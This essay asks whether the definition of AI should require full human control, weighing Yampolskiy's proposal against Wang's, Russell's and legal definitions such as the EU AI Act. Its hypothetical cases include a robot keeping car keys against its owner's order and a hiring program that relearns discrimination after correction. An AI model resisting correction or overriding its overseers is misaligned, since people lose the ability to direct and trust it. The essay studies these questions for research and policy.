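# Should the definition of artificial intelligence require full control?

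## The 2020 debate over the definition of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the name of a research field and, by extension, of the computer systems it produces. The name dates to a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, in which John McCarthy and colleagues conjectured that a machine could simulate any feature of intelligence that was described precisely enough. Researchers have disagreed ever since about what the name covers. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence!*, which outlines a project that collects definitions from more than a hundred scholars and practitioners, Samuel (2026) still found common definitions lacking.

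In 2020 the disagreement became one about safety. The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, which covers research on machines with broad rather than task-specific abilities, had published *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* by Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, and its editors invited other experts to comment. One of them, Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, proposed that only a fully controlled system should count as AI. Under that rule, a machine that outperformed every person at every task would not be AI if its operators could not always direct it.

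Suppose a family buys a household robot and keeps it for ten years. Before delivery, the maker fixes its initial design, which includes the body, the learning rule, the starting goals and a few built-in limits. Everything the robot learns from after that, from deliberate teaching to ordinary days in the house, is its lifelong experience. By the tenth year it cooks dishes the maker never programmed and lets in visitors the maker has never heard of. The same model next door behaves differently because another family taught it. Whether this robot is AI depends on the definition, so it helps to know what such a definition is supposed to do.

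### What a working definition is for

Wang distinguishes two kinds of definition. A dictionary definition describes how people already use a word, and surveys can establish it. A working definition prescribes how to use a word. A researcher adopts one to state what a project is trying to build, and other people may or may not take it up. Wang thinks the dictionary definition of AI is fairly clear, since AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing. That is good enough for a journal reviewer deciding whether a paper is in scope, but not for setting the goal of an engineering project, because AI researchers have been doing many incompatible things.

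The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport drew nearly the same distinction in his commentary, *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2020). He wrote that a prescriptive definition covers what researchers ought or want to work on, while a descriptive one covers what they have tried or achieved. The two can diverge. For example, scientists first conceived of atoms as indivisible and kept the word after they learned otherwise.

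Yampolskiy's condition is prescriptive. Ordinary speakers still call a system "AI" after its operators lose control of it, and a dictionary definition would have to reflect that. But the author of a working definition is proposing a change in usage, so a mismatch with current usage is only one point against it.

Wang judges such proposals by four criteria borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set them out in 1950 for the concept of probability. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) also starts from Carnap's criteria to look for a definition that allows a fair comparison between people and machines.

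The first test is closeness to common usage. A definition of intelligence has to apply to a normal human being, allow for intelligence in animals and machines, and exclude things that most people would not call intelligent, such as a program that sorts a list. It can ignore loose uses, such as advertisers' use of "intelligent" to mean "better". The next test, which Carnap called exactness, is whether the definition draws a sharp boundary. Wang therefore rules out definitions that rely on "mind" or "consciousness" without defining those words. Because he takes intelligence to come in degrees, he also wants the definition to help determine the degree.

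Fruitfulness distinguishes a working definition from a dictionary entry. Designers should be able to use the definition to decide which features of human intelligence they have to reproduce and which they can leave out, and it should give the field problems of its own. Finally, Wang justifies simplicity on the grounds that a simple concept is easier to use and that, with luck, many other features follow from the few it names.

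These tests can conflict, and Wang admits that each researcher weights them subjectively. Two people could agree on every fact about the household robot, and on how well each definition does on each test, and still choose different definitions. Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, warns about the last test in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020). He compares a working definition to a searchlight that should fall on the key aspects of something nobody yet understands well. If the definition is too compact, he argues, it can leave out an essential part, and researchers may end up studying a different phenomenon without knowing it.

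### Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang sorts existing definitions by what they require a machine to have in common with a person. He describes any agent by three sequences: its percepts, its internal states and its actions. Structure-AI requires all three to resemble the human case, which amounts to modelling the brain. Behavior-AI drops the requirement on internal states; the usual example is Alan Turing's imitation game, where a machine succeeds if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. Capability-AI requires only human-like solutions to particular problems, and Function-AI requires only human-like versions of single functions such as planning or perceiving. Wang favours Principle-AI, which requires a machine to resemble a person in the general rule that leads from its whole history of experience to its whole history of behaviour. On this view, a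 household robot need not act like a person, since it has not lived as one, but its behaviour should depend on its own experience in the way that a person's depends on theirs.

His short definition of intelligence is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He arrived at it by contrasting intelligence with ordinary computing. To solve a problem by computation, a programmer specifies the correct output for each input, finds an algorithm that produces it, and runs the algorithm. This method fails when nobody can specify the problem that exactly, when no one has an algorithm for it, or when the algorithm needs more time or memory than the machine has. People face such problems every day and manage, if imperfectly. For example, a family and its robot may both have to make the house pleasant for a difficult aunt.

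The second half of the definition, about insufficiency, describes the conditions under which the system works. Wang breaks it into three demands:

- The system is finite. Its speed and memory stay roughly constant over any period, so it has to manage them. The robot cannot keep every image its cameras have recorded in ten years.
- It works in real time. New tasks arrive while old ones are still running, and every task has a deadline or at least some urgency. A perfect plan for dinner is worthless at midnight.
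- It is open. Nothing restricts the content of what people may tell it or ask of it, as long as they use a form that it can take in. The owners may ask for something the maker never thought of, or tell the robot something that contradicts what it has learned.

In Wang's definition, "insufficient" is a stronger word than "limited". Wang acknowledges the influence of the economist Herbert Simon, who described human decisions as rational within bounds, but points out that a system with bounded means could get by if it accepted only the tasks within its range. His definition excludes such a system, so a robot that turned down every request outside its preset list of tasks would be limited but not intelligent in Wang's sense.

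Adaptation, the other half, means that the system uses its past experience to predict what is coming and to divide its scarce resources among its tasks. Wang means changes within the life of one system, not the evolution of a species. A system counts as adapting if it attempts this, even if it fails. Suppose the robot has learned over eight years that a ring at six o'clock is the grandson, and one evening it opens the door to a burglar. It has still adapted by Wang's standard, because it acted on its past experience, which gave no hint of the burglar. A system can therefore be intelligent under this definition without behaving safely, or even competently.

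For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is an ability that never changes, which people call instinct in animals and computation in machines. "Intelligent" is not a compliment in this sense, because in a house where nothing ever changed, a robot with a fixed program would probably be simpler and more efficient than an intelligent one. Intelligence is useful where the surroundings change, but slowly enough that past experience is still a guide.

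Wang based the design of NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, on his definition. Its inference rules and control routines are mostly built in and do not depend on experience, while its beliefs, desires, goals and skills come mostly from experience and all remain open to revision. Wang calls the built-in part the system's nature and the part that comes from experience its nurture, and he holds that nurture largely determines which practical problems such a system can solve.

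Wang ends his paper with a consequence for safety. Some systems' behaviour comes entirely from their design, while others get most of their knowledge, including moral knowledge, from experience after they start running. He thinks regulators cannot and should not treat the two alike. A robot that left the factory complete would be the first kind of system, and the robot in its tenth year would be the second.

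### The special issue and the survey before it

The journal's editors invited 110 experts to contribute. *Special Issue "On Defining Artificial Intelligence"*, published in March 2020 by Monett, Lewis and colleagues, was a hundred pages long and contained twenty commentaries and one response from Wang. The contributors, who included Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the method of training a system by reward), reached no consensus.

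Some commentators wanted to repair the definition. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, would let success at tasks count for somewhat more, which they think fits better with how people speak of clever animals and human experts. Thórisson called the definition the most important one to date but found "adaptation" too vague, because species adapt as well. He proposed that intelligence is adaptation under constraints that the agent or someone else can set at will, such as doing the dishes without breaking them or doing them before noon. This brings some outside direction into the definition, because a system must be able to work within limits that others choose, but it does not require a guarantee that the system always will.

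Others doubted the project itself. Stone (2020) argued for a wider definition in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*. Rapaport complained that Wang had defined "intelligence" but neglected "artificial". Thórisson saw no difficulty, since "artificial" just means made by people, but Rapaport replied in effect that philosophers have argued for decades over whether something made by people can be intelligent. He also doubted Wang's contrast between intelligence and computation. AI programmers have used heuristics from the beginning, and Rapaport defines a heuristic as an algorithm that solves a neighbouring problem whose solution is good enough for the original one. He proposed the term "computational cognition" for the study of how much of cognition a computer can carry out.

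This objection has some force against the way Wang draws his boundary. It is weaker against the point relevant to control, because a robot that runs entirely on algorithms can still develop habits over ten years that its maker neither chose nor foresaw.

Wang's definition had done better with a larger audience. Two of the issue's editors, Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis, had earlier run a survey on definitions of intelligence, which Monett and Lewis (2018) described in *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*. Of 567 respondents, 58.6% agreed with Wang's definition. CPS-VO, an online research network, posted the invitation as *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*. The invitation went out to professionals from various sectors, so the figure describes the people who chose to answer and not the field as a whole. It is decent evidence that the definition is close to what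 many of them mean by intelligence, but it doesn't show whether they would have liked to see control added. Wang appears to have kept his view, since his home page, *Dr. Pei Wang*, lists a new book whose title translates as *Intelligence Theory: The Logic of Adaptation*.

### Three questions in one proposal

In a three-page commentary, Yampolskiy shifted the debate from what intelligence is to what people can safely live with. He argued that a system should be called AI only if it is under full control. Wang asked how anyone would control a system that adapts by itself, and whether that control would come from its initial design, its experience, or both.

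The proposal and the reply are partly about different questions. The first is what the word "AI" should cover, which is a decision about language and should be argued using Carnap's tests. The second is what people ought to build, which depends on the risks, the benefits and who bears them. The third is what people can control, which has to be answered with proofs, experiments and experience with real machines.

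In the household robot example, how to define AI, whether to sell it, and whether it can be controlled are separate questions. If the family decided that the robot is not AI because they cannot always direct it, it would still cook as before. They could accept Wang's definition, call the robot intelligent, and still believe that no company should sell one. An engineer could prove that some robot of this type always obeys without showing that "AI" ought to mean "obedient machine".

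Yampolskiy's own writings from these years treat intelligence and control as separate concepts. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argued that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, a factual claim that makes sense only if "AI" can also refer to uncontrolled systems. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, defined intelligence in almost the same words as Wang and defined control separately. Under their definition, one system controls another if it can influence the other so as to bring about the states it wants. Control is therefore a relation between two systems, whereas intelligence is an ability of one. An attentive owner might control a robot that a forgetful owner could not, even though the robot is equally intelligent in both cases.

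Separate questions can still affect each other. Whether it is true that "people can control AI" may depend on which machines the definition of AI includes. Yampolskiy grants that people can fully control a program that only plays tic-tac-toe, but he doubts that they can fully control far more capable systems that can rewrite themselves. The facts also limit what anyone can reasonably ask a manufacturer to build. If it turned out that nobody can fully control a machine that keeps learning, the family would have to choose between a robot that stops learning on the day of delivery and one that they can only partly control.

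## The case for making control part of the definition

Wang had left the word "artificial" aside. In his commentary, *On Defining Differences Between Intelligence and Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy made the difference between the two terms depend on full control.

### A heavier meaning for "artificial"

In *Defining "Artificial Intelligence"*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) proposed a simpler definition, under which an entity is an AI if it is both artificial and intelligent, each in the relevant sense. If "artificial" means only "made by people", the household robot is still artificial in its tenth year, whether or not the family can direct it, and so is a machine that escaped from its makers long ago.

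Yampolskiy has to exclude such machines through the meaning of "artificial", because he and Brcic adopted Wang's account of intelligence, which doesn't mention control. Philosophers have drawn conclusions from the word "artificial" before. Rapaport mentions John Searle's argument from biology, which implies that an AI is not intelligent precisely because it is artificial. Yampolskiy's condition has the reverse implication, that an intelligent machine that is out of control is not artificial in the sense he needs.

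Ordinary language gives the proposal a little support. People make artificial limbs and artificial lakes to serve a purpose, and it would be strange to call a limb a prosthesis if it moved regardless of what its wearer wanted. But people usually still call a thing artificial when it fails to serve its purpose, as with an artificial lake that floods the valley. The proposal is therefore at a disadvantage on Carnap's test of closeness to common usage, and it has to compensate by being fruitful.

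Full control is also a demanding standard. In his paper on controllability from the same year, Yampolskiy wrote that complete control over an intelligent system means being able to set every relevant aspect of it. Its operators could keep its performance within a chosen range, such as an IQ of 70 to 80, remove a single ability, such as driving or remembering faces, and install any moral code or final goal. Most importantly, people would keep the "final say in what the system does or doesn't do". All this would have to withstand hackers, incompetent users and malicious insiders. The owners of the household robot lack this control. They can tell it not to let the neighbour in, but they may have no way to make it forget his face, and a stranger with a convincing story might still persuade it to open the door.

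### From the goal of a field to the safety of its machines

The argument for such a strict condition starts from the premise, which Wang accepts, that a definition sets a research field's objective. Researchers, reviewers and funders can then measure projects against that objective.

The usual definitions of AI set a goal that doesn't include control. Schwitzgebel cites two. McCarthy described AI as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, and the standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, describes designing and building agents that perceive their environment and act on it. By either definition, a team has succeeded at AI once its machine is intelligent, even if no one can stop it, and finding a way to stop it would not count as further success.

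Yampolskiy thinks competition makes this worse. He regards friendliness as an extra limit on what a system may do, so he expects unrestricted designs to outperform restricted ones and to dominate in the long run. If he is right, a field that rewards capability alone selects against control.

Developers then add safety late, to a machine that already works. Yampolskiy wrote in 2020 that most AI projects had no integrated safety component and devoted no resources to avoiding side effects. He inferred that the first machine with general, human-level abilities would effectively be a random draw from the designs that are easiest to build, few of which would be safe. He also thought developers would probably have to give a machine harmless motives while designing it, because after release it would be too late. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs his later arguments as numbered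 premises, he finds this so serious because people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but not from existential catastrophes.

If the definition of AI required control, a team whose machine outperformed every rival but ignored its operators could not say it had built AI, and its work would be unfinished. Yampolskiy complains that researchers assume the control problem has a solution, although computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they spend resources on it. His definition would shift the burden of proof, because anyone who wanted to call a machine AI would first have to show that people control it.

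It is not unusual for the definition of a field to include a norm. Rapaport defines computer science partly as the study of how to compute things "efficiently, practically, physically, and ethically". At a 2017 conference in California, AI researchers and others drew up the Asilomar principles, under which research should aim at beneficial rather than undirected intelligence. Yampolskiy lists that principle among the existing statements of the control problem. However, neither precedent fully supports his case for making control part of the definition of AI. Rapaport's "ethically" applies to the work of computer scientists, and a program written for fraud is still a program. "AI" names both a field and the things the field makes, and a norm can govern the field without determining which things count as AI.

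The argument is weakest where it links the neglect of safety to the wording of a goal. Yampolskiy gives no count of projects with and without a safety component, and developers do not pick designs at random, since they test them and discard the ones that misbehave. Under any definition, money and competition would push manufacturers towards capability, but they can also push them towards safety. Yampolskiy quotes Russell's prediction that the whole domestic-robot industry would go out of business if one badly designed robot cooked the family cat for dinner, having failed to recognize that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value.

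The growth of safety research also supports both sides of the argument. Yampolskiy reports that the field of AI safety and security was already producing hundreds of papers and books a year, without any change to the definition of AI. But he calls it a new subfield, and a defender of his proposal would cite that as evidence that the people who study whether a machine is safe work separately from the people who build it.

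### Russell's change to the field's aim

Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the best-known version of this complaint. He also co-wrote the textbook from which a generation of students learned the standard view. In Martin Ford's interview *Stuart J. Russell*, he gives the usual definition, that an entity is intelligent to the extent that its actions are expected to achieve its objectives. This covers both people and machines. For example, a traveller who wants to catch a plane acts intelligently by doing things that tend to get them to the airport.

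The problem with the standard definition is the phrase "its objectives". A machine has no objectives until somebody supplies them, and people are bad at writing down everything they care about. Greater intelligence makes a badly chosen objective more dangerous. Suppose a family tells its household robot to serve a hot meal by seven, and the only meat in the house is the family's cat. If the objective mentions only the meal, a robot that cooks the cat has done well by the standard definition, and a more intelligent robot would find that solution sooner.

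In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell therefore proposes that the field aim for machines whose actions achieve our objectives rather than their own. Since nobody can state human objectives completely, the machine would not follow a fixed list of them but would start out uncertain about what people want and learn from what they do. Such a robot might have no rule about cats, but after seeing a family feed their cat, pay its vet and let it sleep on the sofa, it would at least ask before doing anything that might harm the animal.

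Russell supports the change with a comparison to civil engineering. He observes that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, but just about building bridges. Making a bridge stay up is part of the job, and a good engineer would not leave it to a separate safety department. Russell wants AI researchers to think of benefit to people in the same way. In the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Interview with Stuart Russell*, he says that if the field succeeds, people will need to know how to control the systems it produces, or there will be a catastrophe.

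This is a good argument about what engineers should aim for, and it gives Yampolskiy's proposal much of its appeal, but it fails as an argument about what a word means. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in November 1940, four months after it opened, and people still call it a bridge. Engineers learned much from studying it as a bridge that had failed. Civil engineers use "bridge" for anything people build to carry a road across a gap, and they put the requirement that bridges stay up in their training, codes and inspections.

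Russell applies the same policy to his own terms. In a CNN interview (2023) four years after his book, he still described achieving objectives as the core notion of intelligence that the field had used since the beginning. A machine that pursues the wrong objective well is intelligent in his sense. He thinks people should stop building such machines, but he still calls them AI.

He also asks for AI that benefits people, rather than for full control, although his book is subtitled *AI and the Problem of Control* and the introduction to his Carnegie Council (2020) interview asked how scientists could redesign AI so that people always stay in control. A robot can sometimes benefit its owner by disobeying. If a drunk owner orders it to hand over the car keys, a robot that serves the owner's real preferences might stall until morning. If control means having the final say, a robot that keeps the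 keys is out of control, even though the owner may be grateful the next day.

Yampolskiy sees the same gap but draws the opposite conclusion. He points out that a value-aligned system may refuse a person's explicit order because it is trying to do what the person actually wants. He compares people in that position to babies, whose more capable parents look after them well but don't put them in charge. He also argues that Russell's uncertain machine cannot count as safely controlled, because it doesn't know how it should be doing its job. That reply seems too quick, since a new housekeeper who is unsure how the family likes its eggs is easier to direct than one who is certain and wrong.

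Russell and Yampolskiy both want more than good behaviour on average. On the Schmidt Sciences *Community Perspective* page about his research, Russell says he is working towards provably safe general-purpose AI, built so that people can rigorously understand what it knows, what it wants and what it will do. A system that fell short of Russell's standard would still be AI, though bad AI, whereas Yampolskiy's definition would exclude any system that did not meet his.

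### When no advanced system can qualify

Yampolskiy's own work raises the hardest problem for his proposal. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats his claim that people cannot fully control advanced AI. If that is true and the definition requires full control, no advanced system will ever count as AI, no matter who builds it or how.

The exclusion may extend well beyond the worst case on which the 2020 paper concentrates, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. In the paper's conclusions, Yampolskiy remarks that if a system is not algorithmic, "like a neural network, by definition you don't control it". Today's language models and most image recognition systems are built on neural networks, so taken literally, the remark would mean that almost no current product counts as AI. The tic-tac-toe program, which he does consider fully controllable, would not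 count either, because it never adapts and so is not intelligent. The best remaining candidates are narrow systems that learn, whose mistakes he thinks developers could in theory anticipate because their choices are finite. But a system that accepts only a fixed range of tasks is not open in Wang's sense, and Yampolskiy says that open-ended decision making and control are incompatible. If all of these statements are taken literally, no system is both intelligent enough and controlled enough to be AI.

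That is not a logical contradiction, because a definition can be clear and apply to nothing. Physicists can easily define a perpetual motion machine, though they know it is impossible, and according to *Why They Disagree*, Yampolskiy himself compares permanent control of superintelligence to such a machine. But his own wording conflicts with a definition that includes control. He claims that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, and he also writes that researchers may be able to construct "true AI" with undesirable consequences, which such a definition would hardly allow. He could repair these sentences by writing "advanced intelligent systems", as he sometimes does, but he would still have to find a new everyday name for the machines he is most worried about and persuade other people to use it.

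Another possibility is to treat the definition as an ideal that builders should approach even though none can reach it. Such ideals are common in engineering. A factory can reasonably aim for zero accidents, for example. The reconstruction in *Why They Disagree* equates a guarantee of permanent safety with writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, which gives an idea of how distant this ideal is. Some of what Yampolskiy says fits this reading well. He denies that his results are a reason to give up, and he writes that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts.

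A definition that requires *full* control ignores differences in how much control people have. Suppose one household robot has a reliable off switch and a record of every decision, and another has neither. Both fall short of full control, so neither counts as AI, and the label doesn't help a buyer choose between them. Grading systems by how far people can control them would be more useful, and it would suit Wang, who wants a definition to help determine degrees. Yampolskiy resists this for the largest dangers, where he says there is no such thing as partial safety. Yet in the same paper he describes a middle point at which people give up some capability in return for some control. He expects a system at that point to be very beneficial and to carry only limited risk, but his definition would not count it as AI.

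Yampolskiy's practical advice fits best if the result is read as an argument against building superintelligence. If only a controlled machine is worth having, and nobody can control a superintelligence, then the field should stop trying to make one. He says that limited moratoriums and partial bans on some types of AI should be considered. He also suggests building a collection of narrow systems instead of a single all-powerful one. Each would be easier to control, and together they might do much of the same work.

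Others have reached similar conclusions without changing the definition of AI. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) allows that people might manage a machine with roughly human abilities, but argues that they could not control a superintelligence and calls for preventing its development and building something else. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) and *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) state their demands in their titles, which make sense only if an uncontrolled machine can be AI. Under Yampolskiy's definition, a fully autonomous AI would be a contradiction in terms, so there would be no need to argue against developing one.

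All three arguments against building depend on the claim about what people can control. Someone who accepts that claim and thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would be a disaster already has a reason not to build one, whatever it is called. Someone who rejects the claim will treat Yampolskiy's definition as a demanding specification and keep building.

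## The case for defining AI without mentioning control

People who would keep control out of the definition of AI may want machines to stay under human direction as much as Yampolskiy does, but they would require it through specifications, inspections and laws, as people do with the safety of bridges. For example, a buyer who wants a robot that always obeys can write that into the order without changing the definition of AI.

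Wang answered Yampolskiy by asking where control of an adaptive system would come from, and he did not add control to his definition. His account of how such a system develops suggests why control would fit badly in the definition. *A General Theory of Intelligence Chapter 5. Experience and Socialization* describes an education time, when teachers control the system's experience by giving it prepared material or letting it interact only with a tutor. In the exploration time that follows, they release it to learn on its own. Wang writes that the system's intelligence comes, roughly speaking, from its built-in core, which stays fixed throughout.

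Teachers who control what a pupil sees do not fully control what it does, so even the education time might not satisfy Yampolskiy. If it did, the household robot would be AI in the maker's training room but not in the family's kitchen, even though its core and memories were the same. Wang adds that engineers could copy an educated system's memory into a new one, which would skip its education. It would be odd to say that the original was once AI but the copy never was.

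Wang thinks safety is part of an AI researcher's job. In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, a 2012 exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an institute devoted to the risks of advanced AI, he called the creation of artificial general intelligence both a challenge and an opportunity. He wanted its researchers to use their best judgment to make sure that good things come of it, as scientists and engineers in other fields should. This is a much weaker requirement than full control.

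### Renaming a dangerous machine

Under Yampolskiy's definition, a system would stop being an AI if its laboratory lost control of it, even though it would still be the same machine, with the same goals and the same access to other computers.

Wang makes a general version of this point in his original paper, where he writes that the underlying problem would hardly change if people said "computer intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He cares about the concept a researcher has in mind and regards the word for it as secondary.

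Yampolskiy could reply that he chose the word for its effect on people. The philosopher Charles Stevenson described this use of language in a 1938 article, "Persuasive Definitions". Many words have a descriptive meaning, which is what they refer to, and an emotive meaning, which expresses and stirs feelings about it. A persuasive definition changes what the word refers to but keeps the feelings, so people come to admire or dislike something new.

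Stevenson's example was "culture". He imagined a community that called people cultured if they were widely read and knew the arts. Its members admired such people, so in time the word became a compliment. Then someone who thought reading overrated announced that the true meaning of culture was imaginative sensitivity. He was using the word to get his listeners to transfer their admiration from the well-read to the sensitive, not reporting a discovery about culture.

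Yampolskiy's proposal works in a similar way. The term "AI" attracts money, students and prestige, and he would reserve it for machines that people control. That doesn't make the proposal dishonest. Stevenson did not think all persuasive definitions were tricks, and Yampolskiy made his openly, in a debate about how researchers ought to use the term.

But a persuasive definition needs a word that people want applied to them, and people have not always wanted the label "AI". Wang observes that many researchers identify more closely with a subfield, such as machine learning or robotics, and add or drop the label according to its public image, which has risen and fallen for decades. A company that failed Yampolskiy's test could rename its product "advanced machine learning", and would lose something only if customers, funders or regulators cared more about the label than the product.

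The best reply on Yampolskiy's behalf is that how a field is defined can have practical effects. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper on how to define that field, points out that a discipline's boundaries affect which researchers the public regards as experts and who takes part in political discussions. The effect grows stronger once journals, funding bodies and university departments are organised around those boundaries. If "AI" meant controlled systems, an AI department might hire more people who knew how to control them.

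It might also stop hiring people who study the other kind. Stone warned in his commentary that definitions can exclude, and he objected to using a narrow one to dictate what "counts" as AI. He prefers a definition from a 2016 report on the field's long-term prospects, which describes AI as a science and a set of technologies inspired by the way people use their nervous systems and bodies to sense, learn, reason and act, though the technologies typically work quite differently. That definition includes research on machines that resist their operators. Yampolskiy's would classify such research as something other than AI, so a specialist in these machines would have a weaker claim to speak as an AI expert when one escaped its operators' control. A funder who wants more work on control can get it more directly by paying for it or by requiring a shutdown test for every grant.

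### What a law would cover

A legal definition of AI determines which machines a set of duties applies to, so changing the definition has consequences even if nobody's views change. If a statute covered only controlled systems, its duties would not apply to uncontrolled ones.

Existing definitions do nearly the opposite of requiring full control. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted a definition under which an AI system pursues "human-defined objectives". In 2023 it replaced this phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives", which also covers systems that pick up their objectives from data. Under the revised definition, AI systems differ in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. The OECD recommendation that contains the definition covers control in a separate principle, which calls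 for ways to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses much of the same wording. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy", "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission explained in its February 2025 guidelines that the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. The Act therefore covers some systems that learn nothing after release, which Wang would not call intelligent.

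The definition does require autonomy, which the Commission takes to mean some independence from human involvement. This excludes systems designed to run only with full manual human involvement. The requirement is not quite the reverse of Yampolskiy's rule, since a person can have the final say over a machine that usually acts by itself, but it shows that the drafters gave little weight to control as a mark of AI.

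The EU AI Act makes human oversight a duty separate from its definition of AI. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

A program that ranks job applicants is an easier test case than the household robot, because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, while the robot's risk class would depend on product-safety law. Suppose a company buys such a program and lets it keep learning from the managers' choices. After a year, it has begun to mark down applicants who took time off to care for a relative. The provider corrects it, but within a month it has learned to do so again from new decisions.

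Under the present definition, the program is an AI system both on the day of sale and a year later, because it works with some autonomy, infers its rankings from applications, and adapts. The provider was required to supply a product that people could oversee, and the program's resistance to correction is evidence that it failed to do so. If the product did not meet that requirement, the provider has to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

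If Article 3(1) also included the words "and remains under full human control", the provider might persuade a regulator on the day of sale that the program qualified as an AI system, although by Yampolskiy's standard it probably never did. A year later the program would clearly not qualify, so the duty of oversight, which applies only to AI systems, would no longer apply to it. The provider's best defence would be to prove that it had lost control, while a competitor that had kept control of its own program would still have to meet every obligation in the Act.

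A defender of the proposal could cite Stone, who argued that AI is not a single thing and that governments should therefore make policy sector by sector. An employer who discriminates against carers may break employment law whatever the software is called, so a gap in an AI statute need not leave applicants unprotected. This only partly solves the problem, because rules written for employers may not reach the company that built the program, and a new kind of machine may not belong to any sector yet.

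Legislators could instead treat "AI" as a protected label, like "organic" on food. Only certified farms may use that word, but food law still covers what other farms sell. Similarly, the law could let sellers call a system AI only if people controlled it, and could forbid or restrict all other autonomous learning systems. That would work, but the drafters would need another term for all these systems, controlled or not, and the duties they set out would stay much the same.

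European regulators have since gone further and treated loss of control as something that can happen to AI. The 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission uses in applying the Act, lists loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models should assess and reduce.

### Obedient machines and harmful orders

Yampolskiy wanted the definition to include control for the sake of safety, but a machine under perfect control can still do terrible things. Suppose the owner of the household robot orders it to poison the dog next door. A robot under his full control will obey, and the dog will die without any failure of control.

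Yampolskiy concedes in his paper on controllability that keeping people in charge may lead a machine to act unsafely, because people are not safe to themselves or to others and may give contradictory or "explicitly malevolent orders". He rejects the idea that a machine should follow orders precisely, since orders conflict and language is ambiguous. He mentions the alternative of a machine that acts more like an ideal adviser. This would avoid misreadings and malevolent commands, but its owner would have no more control over it than a drunk owner has over a robot that keeps the car keys. He concludes that people may keep control or hand it over to a machine, but neither option gives them both control and safety.

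If that is right, a definition that requires full control does not identify the safe machines, because it includes a robot that obeys an order to poison someone and excludes one that would refuse.

Yampolskiy might say that the wrong person was in control. He remarks that if a random user is allowed to control an AI, "you are not controlling it", and he states the problem as how *humanity* can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. On this reading, a robot that poisons dogs for one man is out of humanity's control. But this reading keeps the link between control and safety only by adding a condition about whose orders count, and somebody still has to decide whose do when the owner, the maker and the government disagree. He also includes the word "safely", which would be unnecessary if control were enough.

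A better defence is that control is necessary for safety, though not sufficient. Brakes let a decent driver avoid an accident, even though they don't stop a driver from running someone over on purpose. If the robot obeys its owner, the neighbours can call the police, a court can take the robot away and the maker can change the next model. If it obeys nobody, those remedies may fail. This is a strong reason to demand that manufacturers make robots controllable, but it is much weaker when one person directs a machine powerful enough to defeat the police and the courts.

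People can also be harmed when machines obey innocent orders. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe being in control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Controlling other things may help with that, but it is not the same. In their example, a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook stays hungry. People can lose control in this sense through disruption alone, without any machine gaining it. Suppose a storm is coming and every family in a town sends its robot out at dawn to buy all the flour it can carry. Each robot obeys, and by eight o'clock most families have no bread and no way of getting any. A definition based only on whether each robot obeyed would not capture this loss of control.

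### When control itself may be wrong

In "A New Control Problem?" (2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm questioned an assumption both sides have shared so far, that more control over a machine is not bad in itself. In the rest of life, the value of control depends on what someone controls, so self-control is usually a virtue even though complete control over another person is slavery. Writers on AI risk, however, tend to treat having control as good and losing it as bad.

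Nyholm applied this to robots that look and act like people. He worried, partly for symbolic reasons, that the more a robot resembles a human being, the more an owner's wish to control it completely represents something bad. This worry does not depend on the robot having feelings or rights. A family that orders a human-looking robot around all day may be practicing a kind of relationship that nobody should want. Nyholm thought that control over an AI system could be admirable if people could see it as a form of self-control, as they might with a device that worked almost as part of its user.

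In a 2023 reply, Vacek suggested that people should aim for considerable rather than complete control, and should not assume that control over another human being is always wrong. A good deal of control may be unobjectionable where one person acts on another's behalf or answers for what another does. For example, an employer who tells a driver where to go has not enslaved the driver. If such control is acceptable, a robot's resemblance to a person does not by itself show that its owner is wrong to direct it.

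Vacek's reply seems right about the household robot as it is now. Families need to be able to stop a heavy machine that moves around their children, and a symbolic objection is a poor reason to remove the switch. The objection applies even less to the recruitment program, which does not resemble a person. Nyholm's question would become more serious if people built machines whose interests mattered morally, because the harm would then be more than symbolic.

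The kind of machine Vacek recommends would not meet Yampolskiy's definition, because its owner would have considerable but not full control. Chin and colleagues go a little further, saying that people could keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food, even without direct control over AI systems. Yampolskiy would doubt that people could rely on this if the systems were much more capable than they are.

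### Defining the machines to forbid

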